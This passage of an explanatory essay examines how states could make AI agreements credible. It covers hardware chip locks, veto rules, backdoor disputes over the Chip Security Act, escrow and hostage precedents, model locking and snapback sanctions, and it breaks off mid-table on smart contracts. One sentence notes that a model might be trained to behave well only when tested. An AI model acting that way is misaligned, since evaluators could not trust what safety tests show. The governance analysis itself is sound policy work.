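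Modular systems are harder to control. A company could train ten networks with 5 × 10²⁵ operations each and send each question to the network that handles it best. Each network would be legal, but together they would use five times the limit. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single model trained with the same total number of operations, so a lower limit might compensate. Regulators could also ask developers to report their training runs, then look for suspicious groups of similar runs.

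The safety test has weaknesses too, because a company might train a model to behave well only when tested. Some rules also depend on facts outside the chip. For example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

### Simpler locks

Other mechanisms, such as operating licences, need much less analysis of the job. An operating licence is a signed permission that lets a particular chip do certain work until a set date. It has to expire because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a stop signal. If licences last 90 days and expire on different dates, a government that wants to stop a chip has to wait 45 days on average. With one-week licences it waits three or four days, but a breakdown at the licensing office could stop every lawful user within a week.

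If a chip needs a licence to do any work, whoever issues licences can shut it down remotely. Aarne and Petrie see a use for this when a government says some of its chips have gone missing. The other parties may suspect the chips are in a secret data centre, and proof that nobody will license them could restore some confidence. But proving that no one has issued a licence is harder than proving that someone has.

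Another lock limits the links between chips. Training a large model normally requires many chips that exchange data quickly, so the lock could let a chip work freely only in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. A hundred of the chips in the example would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this limit.

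A location lock restricts a chip that can't get a quick enough reply from a trusted server nearby. The server's operator could disable a chip by refusing to answer it, so Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous requests and servers run by several states.

Owners can also lock their own chips into a ruleset for a period they choose, which Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. The owner cannot remove the rules before the period ends and can prove to others that the rules are in place. Two companies could each bind a tenth of their chips at a time, taking turns like Schelling's donors. If they promised to renew their six-month commitments two months early, a company that failed to renew would give its rival two months' warning.

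| Mechanism | What it binds | Who holds the key | How it comes undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Licence for large runs** | Work above a set size | The licensing authority | The authority grants a licence, or a thief steals its signing key |
| **Licence for all use** | The whole chip | The licensing authority | As above |
| **Limit on links** | The size of a cluster | Whoever sets the limit, perhaps at the factory | The owner tampers with the device or trains over slow links |
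| **Location lock** | Where the chip works | Whoever runs the trusted servers | The operator approves another place, or a thief copies the chip's key |
| **Binding commitment** | Whatever the owner has chosen | Nobody, until it expires | It expires, or the owner defeats the device |

Several governments can share the power to license a chip. If the chip needs a licence from only one of three governments, it stops only when all three refuse. If it needs licences from all three, any one of them can stop it by refusing.

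### Three blocs and one ruleset

The same choice arises over the ruleset. In the configuration that Aarne and Petrie consider simplest, a few major states or blocs act as approvers and must all sign every update. Each approver can therefore veto a rule that would harm it.

Suppose there are three blocs, A, B and C, and all chips lock when the current rules expire. A and B would each lose 10 units a month in a lockdown, but C has few AI chips and would lose only 1. C can threaten not to sign the next update unless A and B share their best models. A and B might not believe the threat, since carrying it out would hurt C too, but C could hold out longer. If C had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, it could disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign and lose nothing itself.

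If any two signatures were enough, C could no longer block an update alone. But A and B could sign a rule that slowed down the kind of chip C mainly used, and C would have to install it or let its chips lock. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to insist on a veto for this reason, although states unsure whether they would ever be outvoted might accept majority rule. When a rule needs *k* of *n* votes, a state can block it alone only if it has at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them. Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.

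Vetoes make the rules slow to change and no stricter than the approver most willing to take risks will accept. If each approver independently had a 90 percent chance of supporting an urgent update, three approvers would all sign it 73 percent of the time, and ten would all sign it only 35 percent of the time. At least two of the three would sign it 97 percent of the time.

### Avoiding a lockdown

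Aarne and Petrie's first remedy is to require fewer signatures to extend the existing rules than to change them. It is difficult to choose how many signatures an extension should require.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can force a lockdown by refusing | Who can secretly keep the old rules alive |
|---|---|---|
| **One of three** | Only all three together | Any one bloc |
| **Two of three** | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
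| **All three** | Any one bloc | Only all three together |

The last column matters when the blocs have agreed on stricter rules. If one signature is enough, A can sign the new rules in public, secretly sign an extension of the old ones, and keep using the old rules in a few data centres. Chips could attest to the version they are running and block any return to an earlier one, but A could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and blocks conflicting signatures, but they leave the details to further research.

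A second remedy is a baseline ruleset, to which chips return when the current rules expire. It could permit any work on small clusters and particular models that the approvers had certified as safe. In the example, C's refusal would then interrupt A's and B's most advanced research but leave most everyday services running, so C could not demand as much. But nobody can force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open permanently. A major state would also be unlikely to accept an indefinite halt to its frontier research.

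A third remedy is to allow only changes that loosen the rules. The chips would not require updates, so owners would install a new version only if it gave them more freedom. This would prevent a bloc from extracting concessions by threatening a lockdown, or a majority from imposing new burdens. But nobody could tighten the rules after discovering a new danger or a security flaw, so the first ruleset would have to be very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments adopting such a ruleset after a serious AI incident. At first, data centres could run only approved models, and governments would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. They still could not lower the compute limit as training became more efficient.

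Some governments might prefer the deadlock. Aarne and Petrie note that a veto over research chips would let frontier development continue only with every major party's consent. Chips running hospital or bank systems could keep working under the baseline rules.

### Enforcing an agreement or only verifying it

An agreement that relies only on verification is easy to leave, because a government can order its data centres to start forbidden work at any time and its chips will still be able to do it. Chips that enforce the agreement prevent this, because no party can change the rules alone. States that make chips could still leave by producing ordinary ones, but this would take time and give the others a chance to react.

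Even so, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relies only on verification would probably be more stable. If one side discovers a breach of such an agreement, it can respond immediately with all its own chips. When the chips themselves enforce the agreement, a side that discovers its rival has secretly bypassed the enforcement may remain bound for months while it works out how to free its own chips.

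The earlier stability calculation shows how much a delay in unlocking chips matters. Here the prize is 1.5, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, and each month's lead adds 5 percentage points to the defector's initial 50 percent chance of winning. Suppose the other side discovers a breach after three months. If it can respond immediately, the defector's chance of winning is 65 percent, and defecting is worth 0.88, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. If the other side needs six more months to unlock its chips, the defector's chance rises to 95 percent, and defecting is worth 1.28.

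However, this comparison assumes that the defector's bypass works. An attempt to develop one may fail, and the other side may find out. If the other side always discovered failed attempts and responded by starting an even race, an attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 53 percent. If it discovered one failed attempt in five, a chance above 19 percent would be enough. If it never discovered them, any chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile. Research on a handful of chips in a laboratory is hard to detect, so the danger that worries Aarne and Petrie is real even if a bypass is unlikely to work.

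The kind of bypass matters too, because some have to be repeated on every chip. If a technician needs a day to open each casing without triggering the sensors, a hundred technicians will need a hundred days to unlock ten thousand chips, and somebody may notice in that time. A firmware flaw might let them unlock all the chips in an afternoon.

The parties could also shorten how long a victim stays bound. If each side could release its own chips after a month's public notice, the defector in the example would have a four-month lead and a 70 percent chance of winning, and defecting would be worth slightly less than keeping the agreement. But a longer notice period, which gives everyone more protection from a sudden exit, also keeps the victim of a secret bypass bound for longer, unless the parties trust somebody to decide when a breach has occurred.

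Aarne and Petrie accept that enforcement would be more stable if a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage. They think this is unlikely, since close monitoring would leave a cheat only hours to act. That seems too optimistic, because governments also need time to confirm a breach and agree on a response, which could take weeks. It would also be more dangerous if an agreement that only verifies compliance collapsed, because both sides would be free to use all their chips at once. In the model, a greater danger of catastrophe helps deter defection, but it makes the outcome worse if deterrence fails.

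Enforcing chips have a clearer advantage when a government uses them to control companies and criminal groups within its own country than when two governments use them to bind each other. A government can punish a company that defeats its locks, and it need not fear remaining bound by the same rules while the company breaks them. The locks may also stop people whom no threat of punishment would deter. Two governments could therefore require enforcing chips at home and rely mainly on verifying each other's compliance.

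### Trusting the device

Rival states would have to believe that the device contained no secret weakness, or backdoor, that let its designer take control. They could start with an existing security chip and review every design choice, but companies often sacrifice security to bring chips to market quickly. Anyone can inspect open-source designs such as OpenTitan's, but they may still miss a subtle flaw. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

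A joint design would make backdoors harder to hide, because each side would have to justify its choices to the other. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the casing. Engineers can check software and chip logic mathematically, but they have no comparable way to prove that a physical barrier will resist attack.

If the two sides couldn't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and all data would pass through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither side could approve forbidden work alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the protection from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. But either side could hide a trigger in its processor that produced a false mismatch, which would give it a kill switch for the other's chips.

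Each side could also build the casings for the other's chips, since it would want to make casings that the other couldn't open. Aarne and Petrie would not have the two sides build each other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in those could let one side restrict the other's computing.

Even perfectly designed devices could be compromised during production. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices and distributing devices to customers at random. A cheater that slipped 1,000 compromised devices into a million and then bought 10,000 devices could expect to receive only about ten of the compromised ones. Independent researchers could also obtain randomly chosen devices and try to break them.

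### Backdoors, kill switches and the Chip Security Act

Governments and companies are already arguing over much simpler controls. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company had designed for China under American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied the allegation. A few days later its chief security officer wrote that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors, and should not have them because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

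American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling. It would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft did not require kill switches, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, for further study. A stricter proposal would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling*.

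Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that checking a chip's location by timing its signals doesn't require a backdoor or a kill switch. But it says Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers distrust its products.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The act as drafted also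 offered easier options, including inspections of data centres and statements from companies. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the act, says working prototypes already exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. It complains that the industry wants proof that tracking works at global scale before allowing the deployment that could provide that proof.

Nvidia's position had shifted by 3 December 2026, when its chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). By 9 December, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*). Congress has passed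 a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The act could help create technology that an international agreement would need. Petrie and colleagues expected export controls to encourage investment in secure chips, which governments could later adapt for treaties. But both countries would have to trust the device, and a lock that one designs to control the other's access is a poor basis for that trust. The defence bill also includes a measure that would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If China uses fewer American chips, locks in those chips can do less to enforce an agreement, which would then depend more on chips made in China.

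### Abuse of the controls

Whoever writes the rules for most of the world's AI chips could use them for censorship, commercial advantage or political pressure. Aarne and Petrie propose several safeguards. Governments would put the enforcing devices only on specialised AI chips, not on phones or personal computers, and would commit to using them only against threats to international security. Several major states would have to approve each rule. A baseline ruleset would act as a bill of rights, protecting small computations and certified models from later restrictions.

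Requiring several states to approve the chips' rules lets each state veto a rule that favours another, but it protects much less against rules that all the governments want. For example, they might all like to stop AI models from helping their critics, and the people affected would have no veto. A baseline ruleset would protect those people only if it allowed models powerful enough to be useful to them.

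Devices that only verify compliance give governments less power than devices that enforce it, because owners can see what they are being asked to prove and can refuse an illegal demand. But refusing gives them little protection if the government can close their data centre or arrest them. Aarne and Petrie answer that a determined state can already conduct such surveillance without flexHEGs.

The original idea, developed by the researcher David Dalrymple, would have protected privacy much more. Chips would have enforced the rules without reporting anything, and no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. The rules would also have prevented any later update from requiring chips to report on their owners. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not achieve this. Nobody could yet trust the casings without occasional inspections, and inspectors need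 a register of owners and locations.

Limiting future rules would require a permanent layer of firmware that could recognise a forbidden update. Its designers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely and without error before the first chip left the factory. Petrie and colleagues add that governments that set the rules might not agree to bind themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest writing protections into national laws or constitutions instead. These would be most useful in countries where the people whose computing is restricted can sue the government or vote it out.

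## Escrow, deposits and hostages

A party that can still cheat can make its promise credible by handing over something valuable that it will lose if it cheats. For centuries, rulers gave their own relatives as hostages. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applied the idea to trade between companies. A supplier may have to buy special equipment to serve one customer, like the printer who installed a press for one publisher, and will hesitate to buy it if the customer could cancel. The customer can reassure the supplier by posting a "hostage", such as a bond that it forfeits if it cancels. Williamson contrasted such commitments with threats. Both usually rest on specialised investments that are hard to reverse, but companies make commitments to each other to protect a relationship, whereas a threat is a one-sided move against a rival.

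*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) adds a hostage to a game like the one between A and B in the opening section. B first decides whether to post something of value and loses it only if A slows down and B then races ahead. B gains by posting the hostage, which works like the penalty in that game and so has to be worth more than 1 to B.

A person can make a commitment credible without a contract. An employee who buys a house near a new job gives the employer some assurance that he will stay, since leaving would mean moving again. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would free his victim if he could trust him not to talk. The victim can confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose the victim if he talked.

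### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a party would gain *G* by cheating and would forfeit its deposit *D* with probability *f*. It keeps the gain either way, so cheating is worth *G* − *fD* on average. To deter cheating, the deposit has to be larger than *G*/*f*. With a gain of 100 and a 25 percent chance of forfeit, the deposit has to be more than 400. As with inspections, the chance of forfeit depends on whether somebody detects the cheating and acts on it.

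An honest party can lose its deposit too, for instance if a sensor fails or the holder is corrupt. If this happens with probability *w*, an honest party loses *wD* on average, and the deposit has to be larger than *G*/(*f* − *w*). In the table, the gain *G* is still 100 and the cheat's chance of forfeit *f* is still 25 percent.

| Chance that an honest party forfeits | Deposit needed to deter cheating | Honest party's average loss |
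|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 0 |
| 5% | 500 | 25 |
| 10% | 667 | 67 |
| 15% | 1,000 | 150 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 |
| 25% | No deposit is enough | – |

An honest party should refuse to sign if its average loss is greater than what the agreement is worth to it. If the agreement is worth 60, the party can accept a risk of wrongful forfeit of up to about 9.4 percent. It also loses any extra return the deposit could have earned elsewhere. If that return is 4 percent a year, a deposit of 500 costs the party another 20 a year.

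### What makes a good hostage

A good hostage is valuable to the giver, of little use to the holder and hard to take back. Williamson's example is a king who loves his two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

Money fails this test because it is worth as much to the holder as to the giver. If B's rival holds B's deposit and can keep it after a breach, the rival has a reason to invent a breach. But Raub points out that a forfeit paid to the victim compensates for some of the damage. To keep that compensation without giving the rival this incentive, the parties can use escrow, in which a third party holds the deposit and decides who gets it.

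The holder can also misjudge how much the giver values the hostage. In the twelfth century, King Stephen of England let John Marshal delay surrendering a castle and took John's son William as a guarantee. Friedman recounts in *The Hostage Problem* that John used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William.

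Stephen's reluctance was typical. Kosto, in *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, finds that medieval parties often broke their agreements but rarely executed hostages. Killing a hostage after a breach gains the holder nothing, except perhaps a reputation for carrying out threats, which helps with the next agreement. The threat to enforce a forfeit therefore has to be credible too.

In *Using Hostages to Support Exchange*, Ahmadjian and Oxley (2006) studied Japanese carmakers and their suppliers, some of which were linked by partial shareholdings. They argue that the strength of such arrangements depends on the hostage's value, how long it lasts and how easily the parties can observe it.

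### The Algiers Accords

In January 1981 Iran was holding 52 Americans from the United States embassy in Tehran, and the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets. Neither government wanted to give up what it held first. Algeria mediated, and the two sides accepted the terms in the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the main part of what became known as the Algiers Accords. The exchange had four steps:

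1. The United States moved Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Once the account held $7.955 billion in cash, gold and securities, Algeria's central bank notified both governments, and Iran had to let the hostages leave immediately.
3. The Algerian government certified that all 52 had left Iran safely.
4. Algeria's central bank then told the Bank of England to pay out the money.

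The United States could safely transfer the money first because it went to a third party. If the hostages stayed in Iran, either government could end the deal on 72 hours' notice, and the money would go back to the United States. Iran could then safely release the hostages because Algeria had confirmed that the money was out of American hands.

The United States might still have cancelled while the hostages were on their way out. To prevent this, under the terms the payment would still go ahead if Algeria certified the departure within 72 hours of an American notice to cancel. Once Algeria had certified the departure, neither side could stop the payment.

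The transfer to the Bank of England took place on 20 January, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's award in Case A15 (1986). Algeria's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the hostages were free the same day. Of the money in the account, $3.667 billion repaid bank loans to Iran, $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed debts, and Iran received the remaining $2.87 billion.

The arrangement suited this exchange well because the release was a single event that Algeria could easily confirm, the money kept its value, and the third parties had to hold it only briefly. The United States also promised to lift trade sanctions, transfer more Iranian assets over the following months and stay out of Iran's internal affairs. These promises had less protection, because Iran had nothing comparable to hold once the hostages had left.

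The United States and Iran used a longer-lasting deposit for American claims against Iran. Half of certain later transfers went into a security account until it reached $1 billion, and Iran had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. A treaty published by the Dutch government gave the banks responsible for the account immunity from jurisdiction, which helped protect them from lawsuits over the money. Iran's duty to top up the account was still a promise, although courts in any country could enforce the claims tribunal's awards.

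### Chad's oil account

The World Bank tried to bind the government of Chad, then one of the world's poorest countries, for much longer. A group of oil companies led by ExxonMobil wanted to export Chad's oil through a pipeline across Cameroon, but only if an international development agency took part, and the World Bank agreed to do so. To prepare for the project, Chad passed a law in 1999 that put 10 percent of its direct oil revenue into a fund for future generations and reserved most of the rest for priorities such as health, education and transport. The companies would pay the revenue into an escrow account in London.

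An early warning came in 2000, when Chad's government spent much of a $25 million bonus from the oil companies on military equipment. Oil began to flow in 2003, and the price rose far above the $15 a barrel that planners had assumed. By the end of 2008 Chad had earned almost $4.4 billion, 17 times the forecast, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). Meanwhile, the government faced a rebellion and wanted money for its army.

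On 29 December 2005, after the World Bank refused to agree to changes, Chad amended the law anyway. It abolished the fund for future generations, took the $36 million in it and added security to the list of priorities. It also doubled the share of oil revenue going to the general budget from 15 to 30 percent, as the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006) reported. A week later the World Bank stopped all payouts on its loans to Chad and froze the government's withdrawals from the London account.

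The freeze brought Chad back to negotiations but did not restore the old law. In 2006 the World Bank accepted the end of the fund and released the money. In return, Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its whole budget on priority sectors, but it spent about 58 percent in 2007. The oil companies had also stopped paying into the account for a time, at Chad's request and with the World Bank's consent. One person told the evaluators that the protections on the revenue had proved flimsy.

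In September 2008, at the World Bank's request, Chad repaid the $65.7 million it still owed for the project, about two weeks of that year's oil revenue. The World Bank announced that the arrangements behind its involvement "were not working" and ended its support. The evaluators judged that the programme had failed to reduce poverty or improve government, though Chad probably spent more on the priority sectors than it otherwise would have.

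In the Iranian case, all the money needed for the exchange was in escrow before the hostages left. Chad's revenue arrived over many years, and the World Bank could freeze only what had already reached the account. The Bank's bargaining power shrank once the companies had built the pipeline and Chad was earning far more from oil than it received in aid. Enforcing the forfeit was also awkward, since the frozen money was meant for clinics and schools. It is also much harder to certify that a government is spending well than that 52 people have left a country.

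### Source code and shared keys

Software companies have used escrow for decades. A bank that depends on a supplier's program may worry that nobody could repair it if the supplier went out of business. The supplier therefore deposits the source code, the version of the program that engineers can read and change, with a specialist company. This company releases the code to the bank if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. A careful bank also pays for a test to confirm that the deposited code produces the program, and requires a new deposit with each major version.

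Cryptography can split the holder's role among several parties. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method called secret sharing, in which holders can recover a secret only if at least a chosen number of them combine their shares. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random number, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. The secret is the value of *y* where *x* is 0, and the owner gives each holder a different point on the line where *x* is greater than 0.

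| Holder | *x* | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 11 |
| **B** | 2 | 15 |
| **C** | 3 | 19 |

If A and C compare shares, they see that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step. Going back one step from 11 gives 7. B, acting alone, has only one point, and lines from many starting values pass through it. Practical systems do the same arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

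Two rival governments and a neutral one could control an encrypted AI model by splitting its decryption key into three shares, any two of which would unlock it. They would split the key rather than the model because the key is tiny. No government could open the model alone, and losing one share would not lock it forever. But any two governments could open it without the third knowing, and anyone who saw the whole key could keep a copy. Newer methods avoid the copying problem by letting the holders decrypt data together without ever assembling the key.

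Requiring every share would rule out a secret deal between two holders, but each holder would then have a veto, as with signatures on chip rules. Harack and colleagues point out that if a licence needs five keys kept in five places, an attacker can block all future licences by destroying one key.

### Models and chips in escrow

Source-code escrow and secret sharing are in everyday use. For advanced AI, there are so far only proposals.

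| Proposal | What others would control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Model locking** | The key that decrypts a trained model | The developer can still misuse the model internally |
| **Split models** | A small but essential part of the model | The owner may obtain or rebuild the missing part |
| **Shared cluster** | The computers and the model trained on them | Members may want their own copies |
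| **Chips abroad** | The buildings and their power supply | The host or the owner may seize the chips |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking as a way to delay deployment. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and an international body would hold the decryption keys. Researchers could test the model but not use it outside approved places. The paper recommends combining model locking with limits on training.

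Scher and Thiergart suggest that a country could run most of a model in its own data centres and a small but essential part, such as one layer, in a data centre under international monitoring.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a jointly run computing cluster and compares part of the plan to President Eisenhower's idea of an international bank for nuclear material. Members might use the trained model remotely or receive its weights. Giving them the weights would end any joint control, because a state that returned the file couldn't prove it had kept no copy.

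Model weights also make a poor deposit because they can be copied. A developer that hands over its model and secretly keeps a copy loses nothing when the holder destroys the deposit. Model locking would prevent this only if no unencrypted copy could ever leave the chips.

A holder could instead threaten to give the weights to the developer's rivals after a breach, and a hidden copy would not protect the developer from that. But the weights would then be very useful to the holder, who might steal them or invent a breach. If the model was dangerous, releasing it could harm everyone, so the developer might doubt that the holder would carry out the threat, as John doubted Stephen.

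Weights also lose value as better models appear. Suppose the parties need a deposit worth at least 400 throughout a year, and a model loses half its value every six months. The model has to be worth 1,600 at the start, or the developer has to keep depositing newer ones. A developer planning to cheat would hold back its best model, so the holder would need a way to know what other models the developer had.

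Chips are a better deposit because they are harder to duplicate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States might assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of its speculative options is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American developers would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

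If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and cheat the next day. Depositing chips abroad would help, because the United States could still use them and so could leave them there indefinitely. Patell and Guest also consider returning a deposit some time after the United States reaches a certain level of AI, which would give its rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

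Harack and colleagues see a similar use for the neutral data centres they propose for verification. A state that kept some of its chips in one would lose them if it left the agreement. Rivals could move chips there gradually and in step, so that their commitments grew together. Construction could start soon, but Harack and colleagues warn that nobody has publicly shown how to secure such a site against the most capable attackers.

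The deposit might have to be enormous. In the earlier example of a secret bypass of chip locks, defecting was worth 1.28 and keeping the agreement was worth 1, so defecting gained 0.28. If the chance of forfeit were 25 percent, the deposit would have to be worth about 1.1 to cancel that gain, which is more than the agreement itself is worth. Patell and Guest add that a country made rich by powerful AI might barely notice a loss that looks huge today. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.

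A host holding chips as a hostage would also be tempted to keep them, because it could use them itself. The owner could reduce this temptation by fitting the chips with locks that only it could open. The host could then cut their power or destroy them but not use them, so it would have less reason to keep them.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the giver can't take the deposit back. Iran and the United States could rely on Algeria and the Bank of England because neither side was about to become strong enough to ignore them. A country with a decisive lead in AI might be able to seize its chips from any host, possibly without force. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. The American government can put legal pressure on those companies, so their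 sites would be poor places to hold an American deposit.

Patell and Guest suggest that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on a rival. The attacker would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. But a host that is ready to act within minutes has little time to check whether the alarm is real. A false alarm would destroy an honest owner's chips, and the more likely that is, the less willing honest countries will be to place chips with the host.

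## Sanctions that take effect without a new decision

A host that holds another country's chips as a hostage must still decide to destroy them after a breach, and it may choose not to. Threats of sanctions have the same weakness, because sanctions hurt the sanctioning state's own exporters, and the accused state will offer concessions to avoid them.

Changing the default can solve part of this problem. Suppose five states must all agree to punish a breach, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of wanting to. They will all agree only 17 percent of the time. If the punishment instead starts automatically and all five must agree to stop it, it will go ahead 99.8 percent of the time, even though the states' preferences haven't changed. Trade retaliation in the World Trade Organization already follows a similar rule. The best-known example in arms control is the "snapback" clause of the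 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

### How snapback works

Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The United Nations Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which lifted the sanctions in six earlier resolutions.

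A Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Russia or China could therefore have blocked an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions. Resolution 2231 set out a different procedure:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance", which starts a 30-day clock.
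2. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president has to propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution before the 30 days are up.
4. Unless the Council adopts it, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

Under the snapback clause, a veto can only defeat the resolution that would have spared Iran from sanctions, so Russia and China gave up their power to protect Iran with a veto when they accepted the clause in 2015. Sievers and Daws (2015) report in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact* that some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, complained that others could use the precedent against the United States. Sievers and Daws answer that all five permanent members had to accept the clause,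 and that any of them could block a similar one in future.

The complaining state does not have to prove its complaint, because the clause refers only to what that state "believes". But the parties could still argue about who was entitled to complain. The United States left the deal in 2018, and two years later it claimed, in a letter published by the UN (2020), that resolution 2231 still gave it a "fixed right to initiate snapback". Most other Council members rejected the claim and treated the sanctions as lifted.

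### What happened when Europe used it

By 2025 Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, against the deal's limit of 3.67 percent, and its stockpile was nearly 50 times the permitted size. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained to the Council on 28 August.

South Korea, as the Council's president, proposed the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September it received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, as Mishra (2025) reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. It would have failed even without any vetoes. If the nine opponents had instead needed to pass a resolution restoring the sanctions, Russia and China could have vetoed it. A week later, a Russian and Chinese attempt to extend the relief failed by the same margin, and the clause restored the sanctions on 28 September.

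Russia, China and Iran called the complaint "null and void", according to a UN report on the dispute (2025). They argued that the three European states had broken their own commitments and had not properly completed the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020. Russia, China and Iran also said that resolution 2231 had expired completely on 18 October 2025, while the Europeans said the restored sanctions remained in force.

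The European Union reimposed its own sanctions within days, but Russia and China did not recognise the United Nations measures. The United States later accused Russia of breaking them by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster.

Before the sanctions returned, the analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether its supporters could recreate a panel of experts to help enforce the sanctions. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) shows that they had made little progress. The Council could not agree on a chair for the sanctions committee, and in April Russia and China opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the panel. On 17 September both countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 members had voted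 for, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

The clause had reversed the default for the sanctions but not for the bodies that monitored them. A future agreement could keep its monitors in place until members voted to remove them. This would not make a government that rejected the sanctions apply them, but the monitors would at least record who was breaking them.

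Snapback also required someone to complain. Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021, but the successful complaint came four and a half years later, less than two months before the clause was due to expire. A complaint would bring back all six resolutions at once, so the Europeans had no smaller penalty to try first. When the United States left the deal, Iran had no comparable device to use against it.

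### A deposit run by code

Smart contracts are meant to automate more of these steps. A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that holds assets and transfers them when its conditions are met. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who coined the term in the 1990s, compared it to a vending machine, which takes a coin and releases the goods without a shopkeeper. He also imagined a car bought on credit whose lock would give the bank control if the owner stopped paying, though preferably not while the car was being driven.

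The idea became more practical with blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain together. Rewriting an old entry on Bitcoin's ledger would take most of the network's computing power. Ethereum, which started in 2015, can run programs as well as record payments.

Holden and Malani (2019) point out in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* that automatic payment is not new. A tenant can have her bank pay the rent every month, but she can still spend the money before the payment is due. A smart contract can prevent this by locking the money in advance.

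Suppose developers A and B agree that for a year neither will train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and each puts $250 million into a smart contract.

| Stage | What the program does | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| **Funding** | Starts the agreement if both deposits arrive by 1 March, and otherwise returns the money | Both developers have to pay in |
| **Reporting** | Accepts a monthly report signed by at least two of three monitors | The monitors need access and have to be honest |
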